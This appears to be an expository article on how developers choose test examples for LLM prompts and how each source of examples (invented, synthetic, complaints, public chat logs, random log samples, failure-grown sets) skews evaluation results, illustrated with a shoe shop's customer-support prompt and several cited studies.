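Even the 0.545 may overstate how well the search works. Returning the five pages that students most often needed, whatever the question, also scores 0.545. Those five pages were chosen with hindsight, but the result shows how much of a score can come from a few popular pages.

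The study has some limits as evidence about prompts. The researchers varied the search, not the wording of the instructions, and didn't record whether the final answers were good. The students' questions came from a survey before launch, and people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Some students contributed several questions, so the 322 questions are not fully independent.

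The drop would therefore probably differ in size for other products, but it could happen in the same way. An improvement can depend on a feature that the test examples have and the real inputs lack. If the shop's developer invents long, detailed messages, an instruction to answer each of the customer's points in turn may raise the score, but it won't help a customer who writes only "returns". The questions without a source matter for prompts too. If there is no tracking data, one prompt might produce a made-up delivery date and another a reply that the date isn't known. A test set in which every question has an answer on file won't show that difference.

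### Other comparisons of rankings

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) compared systems' scores on about 100 human and 100 generated questions for each of four document collections. Scores were consistently lower on the human questions. When the researchers varied only the search settings, the two sets of questions mostly agreed on the ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 on the measure with the best agreement. When they varied the language model that wrote the answers, the rankings often disagreed, and for some measures they were closer to reversed.

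The researchers suggest that answers from the same model are alike in style, so simpler questions affect them all in much the same way but affect different models differently. GPT-4o also wrote the generated questions, which may have favoured its own answers. The evidence is weak because each ranking has only four or five systems, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. If the explanation is right, a skewed set should be safer for comparing two prompts that differ by a sentence than for comparing a terse prompt with a chatty one.

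*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines the effect of the mix of questions alone. It sorts questions from 54 public benchmarks by subject and skill, and compares 15 models on them. 29.5% of the pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on art and sport questions, though some of these pairs may have been nearly tied. The paper also assembles test sets for imaginary products. The best model on the set for a legal chatbot was different from the best on a general set, but the top two stayed the same on the set for a guide to traditional Korean arts. The legal set consisted of existing benchmark questions, so the result shows that the choice of model depends on the mix, but not that lawyers would be happier with the new winner.

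These studies compare models or search settings, while Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to the wording of its coding assistant's prompt. To make the assistant write less, the company added a line limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no losses on the company's evaluations, so it released the change on April 16, 2026. While investigating users' complaints about quality, its engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. The original tests had evidently missed some kind of work that the shorter replies made worse. Anthropic doesn't describe how the two sets of evaluations differed, so it's unclear whether matching users' work more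 closely would have caught the problem or whether the company needed more tests.

### Checking the verdict against use

A developer can also check directly whether past verdicts were right, usually with an A/B test, which gives each version of the prompt to a random group of customers and compares the results. Schultzberg proposes keeping a record of each past change's gain on the test examples and its gain in use. If the two gains were correlated for similar changes, the developer has some reason to trust the next test result.

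A judge's ratings may be unrelated to the outcome that matters. Schultzberg used data from 183 experiments in which a website showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described the article. Differences in these ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the differences in clicks. The ratings were precise, but clarity is not what makes people click. A shop whose judge rewards polite replies could have the same problem if its customers mainly care about getting their parcels.

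A record must cover many past changes to be useful. In simulations, Schultzberg tested a rule that released changes on test scores alone and aimed for at most 5% of releases to fail to improve results in use. The rule missed that target 20% of the time with a record of 100 past changes and 6% of the time with 400. Few small shops will have tried even 100 versions of a prompt. The record also stops growing once the developer trusts it, because changes released on their scores alone skip the A/B test. Schultzberg therefore recommends A/B testing a random share of them anyway.

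## How choosing test examples resembles curating a dataset

A shop with no long record of A/B tests can't check whether its test results predict anything, so it depends on having chosen good examples. People who build AI models have done similar work, called *dataset curation*, for much longer. They decide which texts belong in a collection for training or testing a model, remove bad ones, and attach a correct answer, or *label*, to each.

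Curating data is new to most programmers. Liang and colleagues compare ordinary software development with prompt writing, activity by activity, and they mark "data curation" as "N/A" for ordinary software.

### How developers find their examples

In a study published in July 2025, Liang and colleagues reported that developers need to find representative data for their task. Public test sets rarely helped because most of the tasks were too specific, so 14 of the 20 developers in the study built their own, taking examples from the internet or their organisation's files, or labelling examples themselves.

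A freelancer who had written a chatbot about literature described having "to predict how people are going to use" the product. To do this, six developers sorted inputs into categories and picked examples from each. Four reworded inputs they already had.

Sorting messages by category covers only the categories the developer has thought of. A shop's developer might take ten messages each about deliveries, refunds, exchanges and complaints, and still have none from a customer asking about two orders at once. Rewording existing messages adds even less variety, because they still ask about the same things.

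According to the study, the resulting sets still didn't capture the input distribution. Three developers had models generate more examples, and five asked colleagues to attack or stress-test the prompt (one called this a "data bash"). Six gathered feedback from users, the only one of these methods that draws on the people whose inputs the set should represent. One developer said that even after testing on your own data, "you're still not completely sure how good the output is".

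Three developers, all engineers at large technology companies, reported that their prompts did worse for culturally diverse audiences after release. Liang and colleagues connect this to research showing that models and datasets fit Western, college-educated and younger people better than others. We can't tell from three recollections how common the problem is, or whether the model, the instructions or something else caused it. But a test set that included those audiences could have exposed the problem before release, whatever the cause.

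### Problems that dataset curators share

In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who worked with text datasets. Some built tools, and others trained or evaluated models. All ten named data quality as a challenge, but they did not agree on a definition of it.

The participants all checked quality by scanning examples in a spreadsheet. One would read the first ten "and then maybe some in the middle". If 5% of the rows in a dataset are faulty, ten rows drawn at random will include none of them 60% of the time. The first ten rows may do worse, because files are often sorted by date or source. The participants also admitted to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what one already expects. The model developers looked at training data only when a model's outputs surprised them, so a fault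 with unsurprising results could stay in the data indefinitely.

Prompt developers make similar spot checks. Liang and colleagues interviewed one developer who tried prompts by hand on three or four examples before running a larger test. Another, who had built a tool for summarising voice memos, talked to his phone for ten minutes and checked whether the summary made sense.

People in both groups also disagree about what counts as good. A participant at Google said that people couldn't agree on the criteria for safety data, let alone apply them at scale. One prompt developer found the boundary between two labels "fuzzy", and another got wrong labels from colleagues who didn't know what the outcome should be. A better-informed colleague can correct a wrong label, but somebody has to decide where a fuzzy boundary lies, as with the shop's rule about boots worn indoors.

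Another problem the two tasks share is that the data differ from later use. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The team wanted recordings of real conversations between teachers and teaching consultants, but gave up on them because of privacy concerns. Staged conversations were too few and too limited in format, and the team noted that people talk to a consultant differently from how they might write to a chatbot. In the end, the team used a simulated teacher. The researchers observed the team at work, so this account relies less on memory than one based on interviews would.

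Privacy can limit how useful real traffic is as a source of test examples, even when a product has plenty of it. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied product teams at Microsoft, where developers often aren't allowed to read what customers write. About 42% of survey respondents said that their test cases depended heavily on synthetic data because they had little access to real data. Half reported a large gap between measurements on test data and in use.

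### What had changed by 2026

Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 people from nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Some old complaints persisted. Participants had too much data to inspect, and one said the data "was not created for how we use it".

Some teams now use a model to check labels. One engineer's team trained a model on road images and sensor data with labelled lane markings, ran it over the whole dataset, and rechecked the labels that differed strongly from its predictions. This finds mistakes that no human reviewer would have time to find. But the model learned from the same kind of labels, so it will repeat mistakes that the labellers made consistently, and the check will miss them. A prompt developer who asks a model to check the answers in a test set runs a similar risk.

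Participants also judged representativeness by whether the data covered the situations in which a system must behave safely, which is closer to coverage than to matching proportions. One participant, who had analysed car-crash data, said a team could study 10,000 crashes and believe it understood them, even though the most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment. The participant estimated that the missing 10% of crashes accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. The shop's log has a similar gap when customers with complaints phone instead.

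People training large models no longer accepted data unless it was lawful. One participant pointed out that deleting a person's record doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. Deletion is easier with a test set. If a customer asks the shop to delete a message, the developer can remove it and rescore the old prompts on the remaining 39.

Answers in these interviews may differ from those in the earlier study at Google simply because the participants had different jobs. Nine of these 16 participants worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, while everyone in the Google study worked on language models.

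### What a few interviews can establish

A few interviews can show that a practice exists, how people do it and why they think they need it. One honest account is enough to show that a careful developer's test set can miss inputs that users send. When similar complaints come from Google, Microsoft, carmakers and freelancers, they probably aren't specific to one company.

Interviews like these can't establish how common a practice is. Six of the 20 developers (30%) sorted inputs into categories. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of prompt developers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Liang and colleagues instead recruited partly through their own social networks and deliberately looked for people who differed in role, industry and type of prompt. That suits a study meant to find every kind of difficulty, but the proportions mean little. The interviews were also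 in English, which may have excluded some of the people best placed to describe problems with other languages.

The counts have another weakness: they record who mentioned something in a conversation. A developer who never brought up categories may still use them.

Surveys ask everyone the same questions, but the people who reply may not be representative. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people and fewer than 3% replied, perhaps those with the most to complain about. Survey figures are also easy to misread. Nahar and colleagues found that 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing, but van der Maden and colleagues later cited this as teams spending 76.6% of their effort on manual testing.

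### Where prompt test sets differ

Prompt test sets are usually much smaller than other datasets. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a finance evaluation dataset for which 411 professionals wrote 3,853 critiques of answers to 520 queries, or about seven per query. By contrast, one developer in Liang and colleagues' study became more confident after running 50 cases. In a set of 50, each example accounts for two percentage points of the score, so a few odd choices can noticeably change the result. A set that small is also short enough that the developer can reasonably be expected to read every case.

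Large datasets are also built by many people. One participant at Google said that "random teams" contributed parts of the training data and that nobody really reviewed them. Participants in the 2026 study described teams that each owned one stage of the work, with no one responsible for the whole. A prompt developer often does everything alone, which avoids these gaps but means that no one else checks the work. If the shop's developer wrongly assumes that each customer writes about one order, both the instructions and the test messages will cover only that case, and the prompt will pass despite the mistake.

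Another difference is speed. Retraining a model on a corrected dataset can be slow and expensive, but a developer can change a sentence in a prompt and rerun 40 examples within minutes. They may do this 30 times in a day, using the same 40 examples to guide every change. In early studies of prompt writing, researchers noticed prompts coming to fit their examples too closely. The test set can also change quickly, as in the system that Lee and Kahng built, which adds examples as failures turn up.

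### Standards that shift while the developer reads

One difference is that the criteria for a good output can change during grading, whereas makers of benchmarks usually assume they are settled beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced developers grade outputs and found that grading changed the criteria. They call this *criteria drift*.

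The outputs came from a prompt that extracted the names of things mentioned in tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade these outputs, but they settled on some of those criteria only while grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another, who had not considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

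When the grading standard drifts, scores from before and after the change aren't comparable unless somebody regrades the earlier outputs. Suppose the shop's old prompt passes on 34 of 40 messages. While reading a revised prompt's replies, the developer decides that an answer about worn shoes must explain whether indoor wear counts. The revised prompt passes on 33 under this stricter standard, so it looks slightly worse. But when the developer regrades the old prompt's saved replies the same way, only 31 pass, so the revision is better.

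Changing a standard doesn't always improve it. The rule about indoor wear is a requirement that the developer had overlooked, but moving from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" might be a sensible correction or might lower the standard to what the model can manage. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that experts and lay users changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. Some themes became less common in the later criteria, perhaps because concrete examples had narrowed people's attention.

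The choice of test examples influences the requirements for a prompt as well as its score. If a test set contains no Spanish messages, for example, nothing in it leads the developer to decide whether the model should reply to them in Spanish.

Grading more outputs may not settle the criteria. Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria depend partly on the outputs, so a new prompt or model can change them again. They studied nine people in short sessions, which can't show how long this drift lasts in a real project. Their evidence is consistent with the account of one developer, who told Liang and colleagues that about 80% of the requirements came from observation.

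### What a datasheet would add

Dataset builders can partly remedy undocumented choices by documenting each dataset in a standard way. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions about its contents, collection method and purpose.

*CodeEval* (2026), a set of programming problems for testing models, includes a completed datasheet. It records that the researchers wrote every item by hand between November 2023 and July 2025. They answered "N/A" to the question about how they sampled from a larger collection. There was no larger collection, so a score on these items is not an estimate of performance on one.

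The shop could keep a simpler record. Suppose it shows that 25 of the 40 messages came from last March's inbox and that the developer invented the other 15. It also shows that all 40 are in English and that one person wrote all the expected answers. A new colleague can then split the 34 passes by source. If the prompt passed on 20 of the 25 real messages and 14 of the 15 invented ones, its success rates are 80% and 93%, so the overall 85% overstates how well it did on real messages.

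For prompts, it is especially important to record which version of the standard each verdict was based on and whether the developer consulted the example while revising the prompt. Examples consulted during revision no longer belong in a held-out set. If the developer drew messages from a larger file, the record should also give the number of messages of each kind in that file, because reweighting the score requires those counts.

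Few teams seem to do much of this. Only six of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed described documenting their evaluation methods, and one remarked that "people are not used to documenting things". Gopinath and colleagues want to go further and attach evidence of origin, verification and permitted use to every piece of data, including synthetic examples, but they have not yet tested whether this improves results. For a set of 40 messages, the work would take perhaps an hour, which seems worthwhile even without such a test. A datasheet makes any skew in the set easier to see, though it doesn't correct it.

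### The case for informal checks

Many developers begin without a test set. In an April 2026 study, van der Maden and colleagues found that 12 of 19 participants started with vibe checks, trying a few inputs and seeing whether the outputs felt right. They argue that vibe checks may be "necessary adaptations" to language models rather than failures of method, whereas earlier researchers had treated reliance on manual testing as a problem that better metrics would solve.

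There are good reasons to check outputs informally. Many products need qualities that nobody has defined well enough to measure, such as humour or a fictional character's voice. If developers discover their criteria by reading outputs, a team that starts with a fixed metric may measure the wrong thing. Public benchmarks are no substitute, and one participant called them "bordering on useless" for production. Informal checks can also be disciplined. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran similar prompts for different characters, asked whether each result sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded marks out of ten in a "gigantic spreadsheet".

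Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, provide some experimental evidence that people can learn things a standard test doesn't show by trying their own tasks and judging the answers by their own taste, though the study compared models rather than prompts. They had a model rewrite programming problems to suit a particular user, such as a beginner, and had other models judge the answers from that user's point of view. For the beginner, one model in a pair won 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% when the problems were reworded but not personalised, and 77% when they were personalised. These users were only descriptions given to a model, not real people.

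The interviews show that practitioners find vibe checks indispensable. The study compared no outcomes, so it doesn't show whether products tested this way work better. In a vibe check, a developer chooses some inputs and then judges the outputs. The reasons above mostly support judging by feel and give much less support to inventing the inputs on the spot. The designer could have used the same ear for dialogue to judge outputs for requests from real writers.

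Informal checks are weakest when developers invent the inputs. Some participants found it hard to imagine what users would ask, and some tested only the "happy path", in which users behave as the designer expects. If a prompt passes on 40 randomly drawn messages, the developer has some evidence that failures are uncommon among all the messages, but 40 invented messages don't provide this evidence because they can't include the kinds the developer never thought of.

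The people judging outputs can also miss problems that other users would notice. One team gave its training-support chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. "It didn't seem patronizing to us," a team member recalled. More checks by the same people would probably not have changed their minds. If the preferred model depends on who is asking as much as the experiment with imagined users suggests, a developer's own vibe check is mainly informative about users like the developer.

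The shop can still use informal judgment. The developer could ask whoever answers the phone for the last 20 questions from customers, run those through the prompt, and have two people who didn't write the instructions read the replies.

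## Where test examples come from and how each source is skewed

The person who answers the shop's phone can supply 20 real questions, but they all come from people who phone, and a caller who shouted is easier to remember than one who asked about opening hours. Other sources are skewed too. Whether a message gets into a test set depends partly on how often customers send it, but may also depend on whether the developer thought of it, whether the reply annoyed somebody enough to report it, or whether the website had a box to type it in.

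### Examples the author writes

Developers who invent test examples usually have the prompt's instructions in mind. If a shoe shop's prompt covers sale items and a 30-day return limit, the invented messages will probably include one about returning a sale item and one about returning shoes on day 31. These cases are worth testing, but the developer has already written rules for them. The resulting set over-represents cases the prompt covers and leaves out those the developer overlooked, such as a customer returning boots worn indoors.

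Invented messages also tend to be tidier than real ones. *WildChat* (2024), a paper on a large public collection of chatbot conversations, reports that users often don't say what they want, mix languages and change the subject. One user asked whether a Chinese phrase was a compliment and in the next message asked for the equation of a circle. Another typed "make a ceer model paragraph".

Tidy examples can hide faults. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a tool that looks for passwords and access keys accidentally left in code. The model has to judge one flagged value, but in real code it may instead judge a nearby value with a more suspicious name and give a plausible explanation. Test examples with only one candidate value wouldn't reveal this mistake. The shop could have the same problem when a customer quotes two order numbers and asks about the second.

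### Colleagues who try to break the prompt

Colleagues can supply inputs that the prompt's author didn't think of. Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners in Korea for an hour each about products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. Some tested irrelevant or nonsensical requests, because customers "try anything" with a public chatbot. Teams selling to large companies put a lot of effort into testing abusive and sexually explicit messages, and things a particular client had forbidden, such as mentioning a competitor. They sometimes paid outside firms to write these tests. The resulting tests were often just a list in a shared document.

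Colleagues asked to break a prompt will send attacks, jokes and trick questions, and very few routine messages about parcels. The pass rate then depends largely on how inventive they are. They also know the product too well, so they might ask about an "exchange-only item" where a customer would write about "the boots I got in January". This kind of testing is good for finding faults, but it doesn't show how many customers will encounter them.

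### Synthetic examples

The quickest way to get a hundred inputs is to ask a language model for a hundred inputs. Both OpenAI and Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, warn that this produces repetitive ones. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach a course on testing AI products, and their recipe has become a common one:

1. Choose a few *dimensions* along which inputs vary, preferably ones likely to cause failures. For customer support, these could be the type of issue, the customer's mood, and whether the issue is new.
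2. List the values of each dimension, such as "frustrated", "neutral" and "happy".
3. Combine one value from each dimension. Husain and Shankar recommend writing the first 20 combinations by hand, to get to know the problem, and then having a model produce more.
4. In a separate request, have the model turn each combination into a message. Keeping this step separate makes the phrasing less repetitive.

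OpenAI suggests then roughening the messages by adding slang, mistakes or irrelevant details.

The third step causes trouble when the values don't vary independently. OpenAI's example, an assistant for a company that rents out apartments, has three channels (voice, chat and text), three intents (booking a tour, maintenance and general enquiries) and two personas (a prospective resident and an agency), which makes 18 combinations. Three of these pair a prospective resident with maintenance, so if the developer used every combination equally, a sixth of the test set would be maintenance requests from people who don't live there.

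Husain and Shankar suggest two ways to handle invalid combinations. When most combinations are valid, the developer can generate them all and have a model filter out the invalid ones. When many are invalid, the model can propose combinations directly, which gives more realistic ones but tends to miss rare cases.

Filtering removes the impossible combinations, but the remaining ones may still be in the wrong proportions. Suppose 10% of the shop's messages are complaints and 15% of all messages are angry. A developer who knows both figures and draws topic and mood independently will get

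$$0.10 \times 0.15 = 1.5\%$$

angry complaints and 8.5% calm ones. If in fact four in five complaints are angry, the true shares are 8% and 2%. The synthetic set has the right share of complaints and the right share of anger, but most of its complaints are calm when most real ones are angry.

The last step, turning a combination into a message, can also go wrong. Husain and Shankar's sample combination for a recipe app is vegan, Italian and multi-step, which becomes a request for a dairy-free lasagna that the user can prepare a day ahead. A beef lasagna without cheese would satisfy that request. A developer who labeled it "vegan" would be testing a dairy-free request instead, so it helps to check the messages against their labels.

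The wording of the request to the generator can matter more than any of this. Lee and Kahng tested it with four imaginary moderators of online comments, each of whom followed fixed rules, such as rejecting all profanity, so a program could check a moderation prompt's verdicts. When they asked a model for typical comments, the prompt misjudged about 3% of them. When they asked for comments that would make the prompt fail, it misjudged 50%, and when they asked for cases that the instructions left unclear, it misjudged 64%. A developer could thus report a success rate of 97%, 50% or 36%, depending on the request. On 20 real comments, eight of which the researchers had chosen because they were borderline, the starting instructions agreed with these moderators only 40% of the time.

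### Real and synthetic queries compared

Research on search engines provides some of the best evidence on how synthetic inputs differ from real ones. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared 51 human queries with 31 synthetic ones, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, an older model. By the paper's word counts, the human queries average just under six words and the synthetic ones between eight and nine. The word "the" appears seven times in the 51 human queries and 15 times in the 31 synthetic ones.

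Search systems generally scored higher on the synthetic queries. After allowing for length and difficulty, queries written by GPT-4 raised scores by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings were less affected, with moderate to high correlations between the two kinds of query, but GPT-4's queries tended to favour systems that used GPT models. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only 31 synthetic queries, all from one collection.

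*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) is a newer and larger study. It compares 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish national encyclopedia with 1,000 that GPT-5.2 wrote from the encyclopedia's articles. An older model then rewrote the synthetic queries twice, once as short keyword phrases and once as natural questions. Real queries averaged 7 words, and a typical one was "human anatomy". The synthetic sets averaged 10 to 20 words. The keyword phrases were shorter than the original synthetic queries but still had a richer vocabulary than real queries, as in "impressionism French painting 19th-century style".

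The researchers wanted to know whether the encyclopedia needed a slower kind of search, in which a language model first writes an imaginary answer and the system then looks for similar text. This search took 96 seconds per answer, compared with 37 for an ordinary search. The ordinary search found something for 72% of real queries and the slower one for 86%, a gain of 14 points. On synthetic keyword phrases the gain was 33 points, so the synthetic queries made the slower search look more than twice as useful as it was.

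Hussain and Nielbo put the contrast more strongly, saying that synthetic queries imply over 90% of queries need a model's help, against 27.8% of real ones. Those figures don't seem comparable, because the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the ordinary search found nothing. The paper's other results suggest that the same measure would give about 40% for the keyword phrases. The difference is still large enough to affect what the encyclopedia should pay for.

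Synthetic queries made the ordinary search look worse in Denmark, but they made every search set-up look better in Kucia and Gawlik's study of students in Warsaw. A developer therefore can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting a fixed number of points. In both cases, the generator wrote its questions from documents in the collection, whereas a person searching an encyclopedia hasn't read the article yet and may not know the words it uses.

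Model-written queries can vary more in sentence structure than human ones and still lead to different evaluation results, as in one earlier comparison reviewed in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026). Conversations add another difficulty, because a model has to play the user for several turns. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that models in this role struggle to stick to their assigned goals.

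Husain and Shankar's longer guide, *AI Evals*, lists areas where synthetic examples are especially doubtful: specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, languages with little training text, and groups of users whom models may misrepresent. Developers are also likely to have few real examples in these areas and to be less able to tell whether a synthetic one is realistic.

### Public collections of conversations

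A developer without users can draw test examples from published conversations between other people and chatbots. The best-known collection is WildChat, which contains over a million conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected them by offering two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's models, through Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Users had to agree to let the researchers keep and publish their conversations.

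WildChat offered free access to a good model through Hugging Face, whose visitors are probably more technical than most people, and free access appeals most to people who want to use a model a lot. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat because of a few prolific users. When the researchers limited the influence of any one internet address, it fell to fifth and explanations came first. *Clio* (2024), which compared WildChat with use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, found that a large share of WildChat consisted of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found large numbers of identical templates for jobs such as translation. These apparently came from people who had connected the free chatbot to their own programs, and they may be the closest thing in WildChat to an application's traffic.

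ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to share, and *Trust No Bot* suggests that this explains its higher rates of explanation, information retrieval and coding. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes the site where LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected as having a "gamified" interface for comparing 25 models head to head. People comparing models may well ask things they don't need to know.

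WildChat's conversations are with a general chatbot, which is a bigger problem for most applications. Hardly anyone asks a general chatbot where their parcel is, because it has no access to a shop's orders. A shop's developer can learn from WildChat how people misspell, ramble and switch languages, but needs another source to learn what customers ask about and how often.

### Complaints and ratings

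Once a product has users, some of them report bad replies. These reports contain real inputs in customers' own words, and each comes with a hint about what went wrong. But they overrepresent the customers who are most inclined to report. Suppose 10,000 customers write to the shop, prompt A fails at the rates given earlier, and a customer's likelihood of reporting a bad reply depends on their problem.

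| Kind of message | Messages | Failures | Share of failures reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 6,000 | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Refunds | 3,000 | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 700 | 20% | 140 |
| All messages | 10,000 | 1,600 | | 176 |

Complaints are 10% of the messages and 44% of the failures, but 80% of the reports. A developer who built the test set from reports would miss almost all of the 300 failures on order status. Customers also can't report mistakes they haven't noticed. A customer who is wrongly told that sale items are refundable may give the reply five stars.

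Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends turning user-reported failures into tests and claims this "ensures your suite reflects actual usage". But it also describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe issues. Tests built from these reports therefore contain real inputs, but not in the proportions found in actual usage.

Reports can also be hard to interpret. GitHub found that a dismissed warning about a leaked password wasn't necessarily false. The programmer who dismissed it might have already changed the password, accepted the risk, or wanted the warning out of the way. Similarly, a customer may give a correct reply a low rating because they dislike the shop's returns policy. If the developer records that reply as a failure, a later prompt could pass the test by producing a reply that promises a refund the shop doesn't offer.

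### Random samples of logs

A random sample of logged messages comes closest to the input distribution, because the selection doesn't depend on what anyone imagines or gets angry about. NVIDIA's *Design a customer evaluation* calls a year of a customer's production traffic, with the exact inputs and correct labels, the "dream scenario", but says it almost never happens.

Even this sample covers only current users doing what the product now allows. It leaves out customers who have given up and phone instead, and Spanish customers if the shop doesn't yet deliver to Spain. If the message box is on the order page, people who want advice before buying can't easily use it. If the box doesn't accept photographs, customers will describe a torn seam in words. After the shop adds an upload button, many will write "see photo", a kind of input that no old log contains.

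The old prompt also influences the messages in the log. Suppose prompt A answers most questions about parcels by asking for an order number. The log will then contain many messages that are just a five-digit number. A new prompt that gets the number from the customer's account would never receive those messages, so a test set that includes them would partly measure how well the new prompt handles replies to the old prompt's question.

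A developer can sample either messages or customers. If one reseller sends 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 messages, about four of 40 random messages will be from that reseller. That proportion is right for estimating the share of messages that get a good reply. To estimate the share of customers who get good service, the developer should pick customers at random and then one message from each.

A small random sample will contain few failures and may contain no rare ones, so developers often search the logs for promising cases as well. *AI Evals* describes several methods, each with its own skew. Developers can group similar messages and take some from each group, but the result depends on how the software measures similarity. They can look at extreme cases, such as very long conversations, although length may have nothing to do with quality. They can also have a model flag likely failures, but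 it will mostly find familiar kinds. The guide recommends keeping some random examples in every batch, which may reveal faults that all these searches would miss.

### Test sets grown from failures

Many developers start with a few examples and add failures as they come up, without ever choosing a source. The practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed described this process as never-ending. Users kept finding cases nobody had expected, and the team would add a rule to the prompt and try it on a handful of inputs. One practitioner had spent two months adjusting prompts until "at some point we just had to settle". Another could get human reviewers to check the outputs only about once a month.

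Lee and Kahng built their software to make this process more systematic. The bank chatbot went through one round of its loop, in which the developer finds a bad reply, gives a reason, tries similar inputs, revises the prompt and retests. To help find bad replies, a model reads the current instructions and writes inputs for which those instructions seem unclear. The developer can write the reason or pick one of two suggestions. The three similar inputs, called *neighbours*, must keep the original's trigger and style without widening the scope. The developer also marks the replies to these, and can edit or reject the software's proposed revision. The failure and its neighbours then join the test set. At each retest, a model gives provisional verdicts guided by the developer's earlier ones, and the developer can overrule them.

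To test the software, the researchers recruited 16 university students in South Korea who had some background in AI. Each student wrote two prompts for moderating comments, one for a campus forum and one for restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each. They used the full loop for one prompt and a simpler version for the other, in which they invented test comments and revised the prompt without help. Both versions started with the same three examples.

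Afterwards, each student judged 20 real comments from a similar website, and the researchers compared those judgments with the results of the student's finished prompt. They measured agreement with *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed problems and false alarms.

| Result | Inventing examples by hand | Using the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples per student | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Share of 24 categories covered | 49% | 58% |
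| Examples marked as failures at least once | 23 of 86 (26.7%) | 93 of 179 (51.9%) |
| F1 on 20 real comments | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The improvement in F1 is encouraging, because it was measured on real comments that the students hadn't used for revision, and a difference of that size would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But unlike the simpler version, the loop also suggested changes to the prompt, so the better test examples may account for only part of the improvement. A simulation with the four imaginary moderators gives some idea of how much the reasons and neighbours contribute. One revision with them raised accuracy on the real comments from 40% to 50%, and one without them raised it to 43%. After eight rounds of the full loop, accuracy was 59%, which is still poor for a yes-or-no decision.

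Nearly twice as many examples covered only modestly more categories, an average of 13.8 instead of 11.7. One participant complained that the generated comments seemed similar. The similarity is partly intended, because neighbours are supposed to resemble the original failure.

The F1 scores also don't predict how well the software would do on a real forum. Each set of 20 comments contained eight borderline cases, nine clearly acceptable comments and three that clearly broke the rules. The researchers chose this mixture to make the test challenging. The mixture is fair to both versions of the software, but it probably has a much higher proportion of borderline comments than a real forum would.

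As the table shows, more than half the examples in the grown sets had exposed a failure at some point, twice the rate among invented ones. The loop searches for failures and then makes three more inputs like each one it finds. The proportion of failures therefore depends on how hard the developer looked, so a score on such a set doesn't estimate quality in use.

A test set that over-represents failures can give results that are far off. Suppose the shop's developer reads 1,000 random messages and finds that prompt A fails on 160. They keep all 160 failures and every tenth success, for a set of 244. Two people then revise the prompt. Across the original 1,000 messages, one revision fixes 120 failures and breaks 50 good replies. The other adds a heavy-handed rule that fixes 30 failures and breaks 100 good replies.

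| Prompt | Score on 1,000 random messages | Score on the 244 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 84% | 34% |
| First revision | 91% | 82% |
| Heavy-handed revision | 77% | 43% |

The first revision improves the prompt by 7 points in use, but by 47 points on the grown set. The heavy-handed revision makes the prompt 7 points worse in use, yet it scores 8 points higher on the grown set. Most of the cases it breaks are missing from that set because the developer discarded nine in ten of the cases the original prompt handled correctly.

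Scores on a test set grown by adding failures can also rise when nothing has changed. If a prompt gets a certain message right half the time, the message may be added after a bad reply and then have an even chance of passing on the next run. Running each failed message several times before adding it would show which ones fail only some of the time.

Grown sets are very good at catching errors that come back. If the developer fixed the replies about sale items in March and a new sentence about refunds undoes the fix in June, the March examples will fail again. For this purpose, how common such messages are doesn't matter. Anthropic calls these tests regression evals and advises that they should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any drop is a warning. It separates them from tests of things the product can't yet do well, which should start with a low pass rate and can join the regression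 tests once the product passes them reliably.

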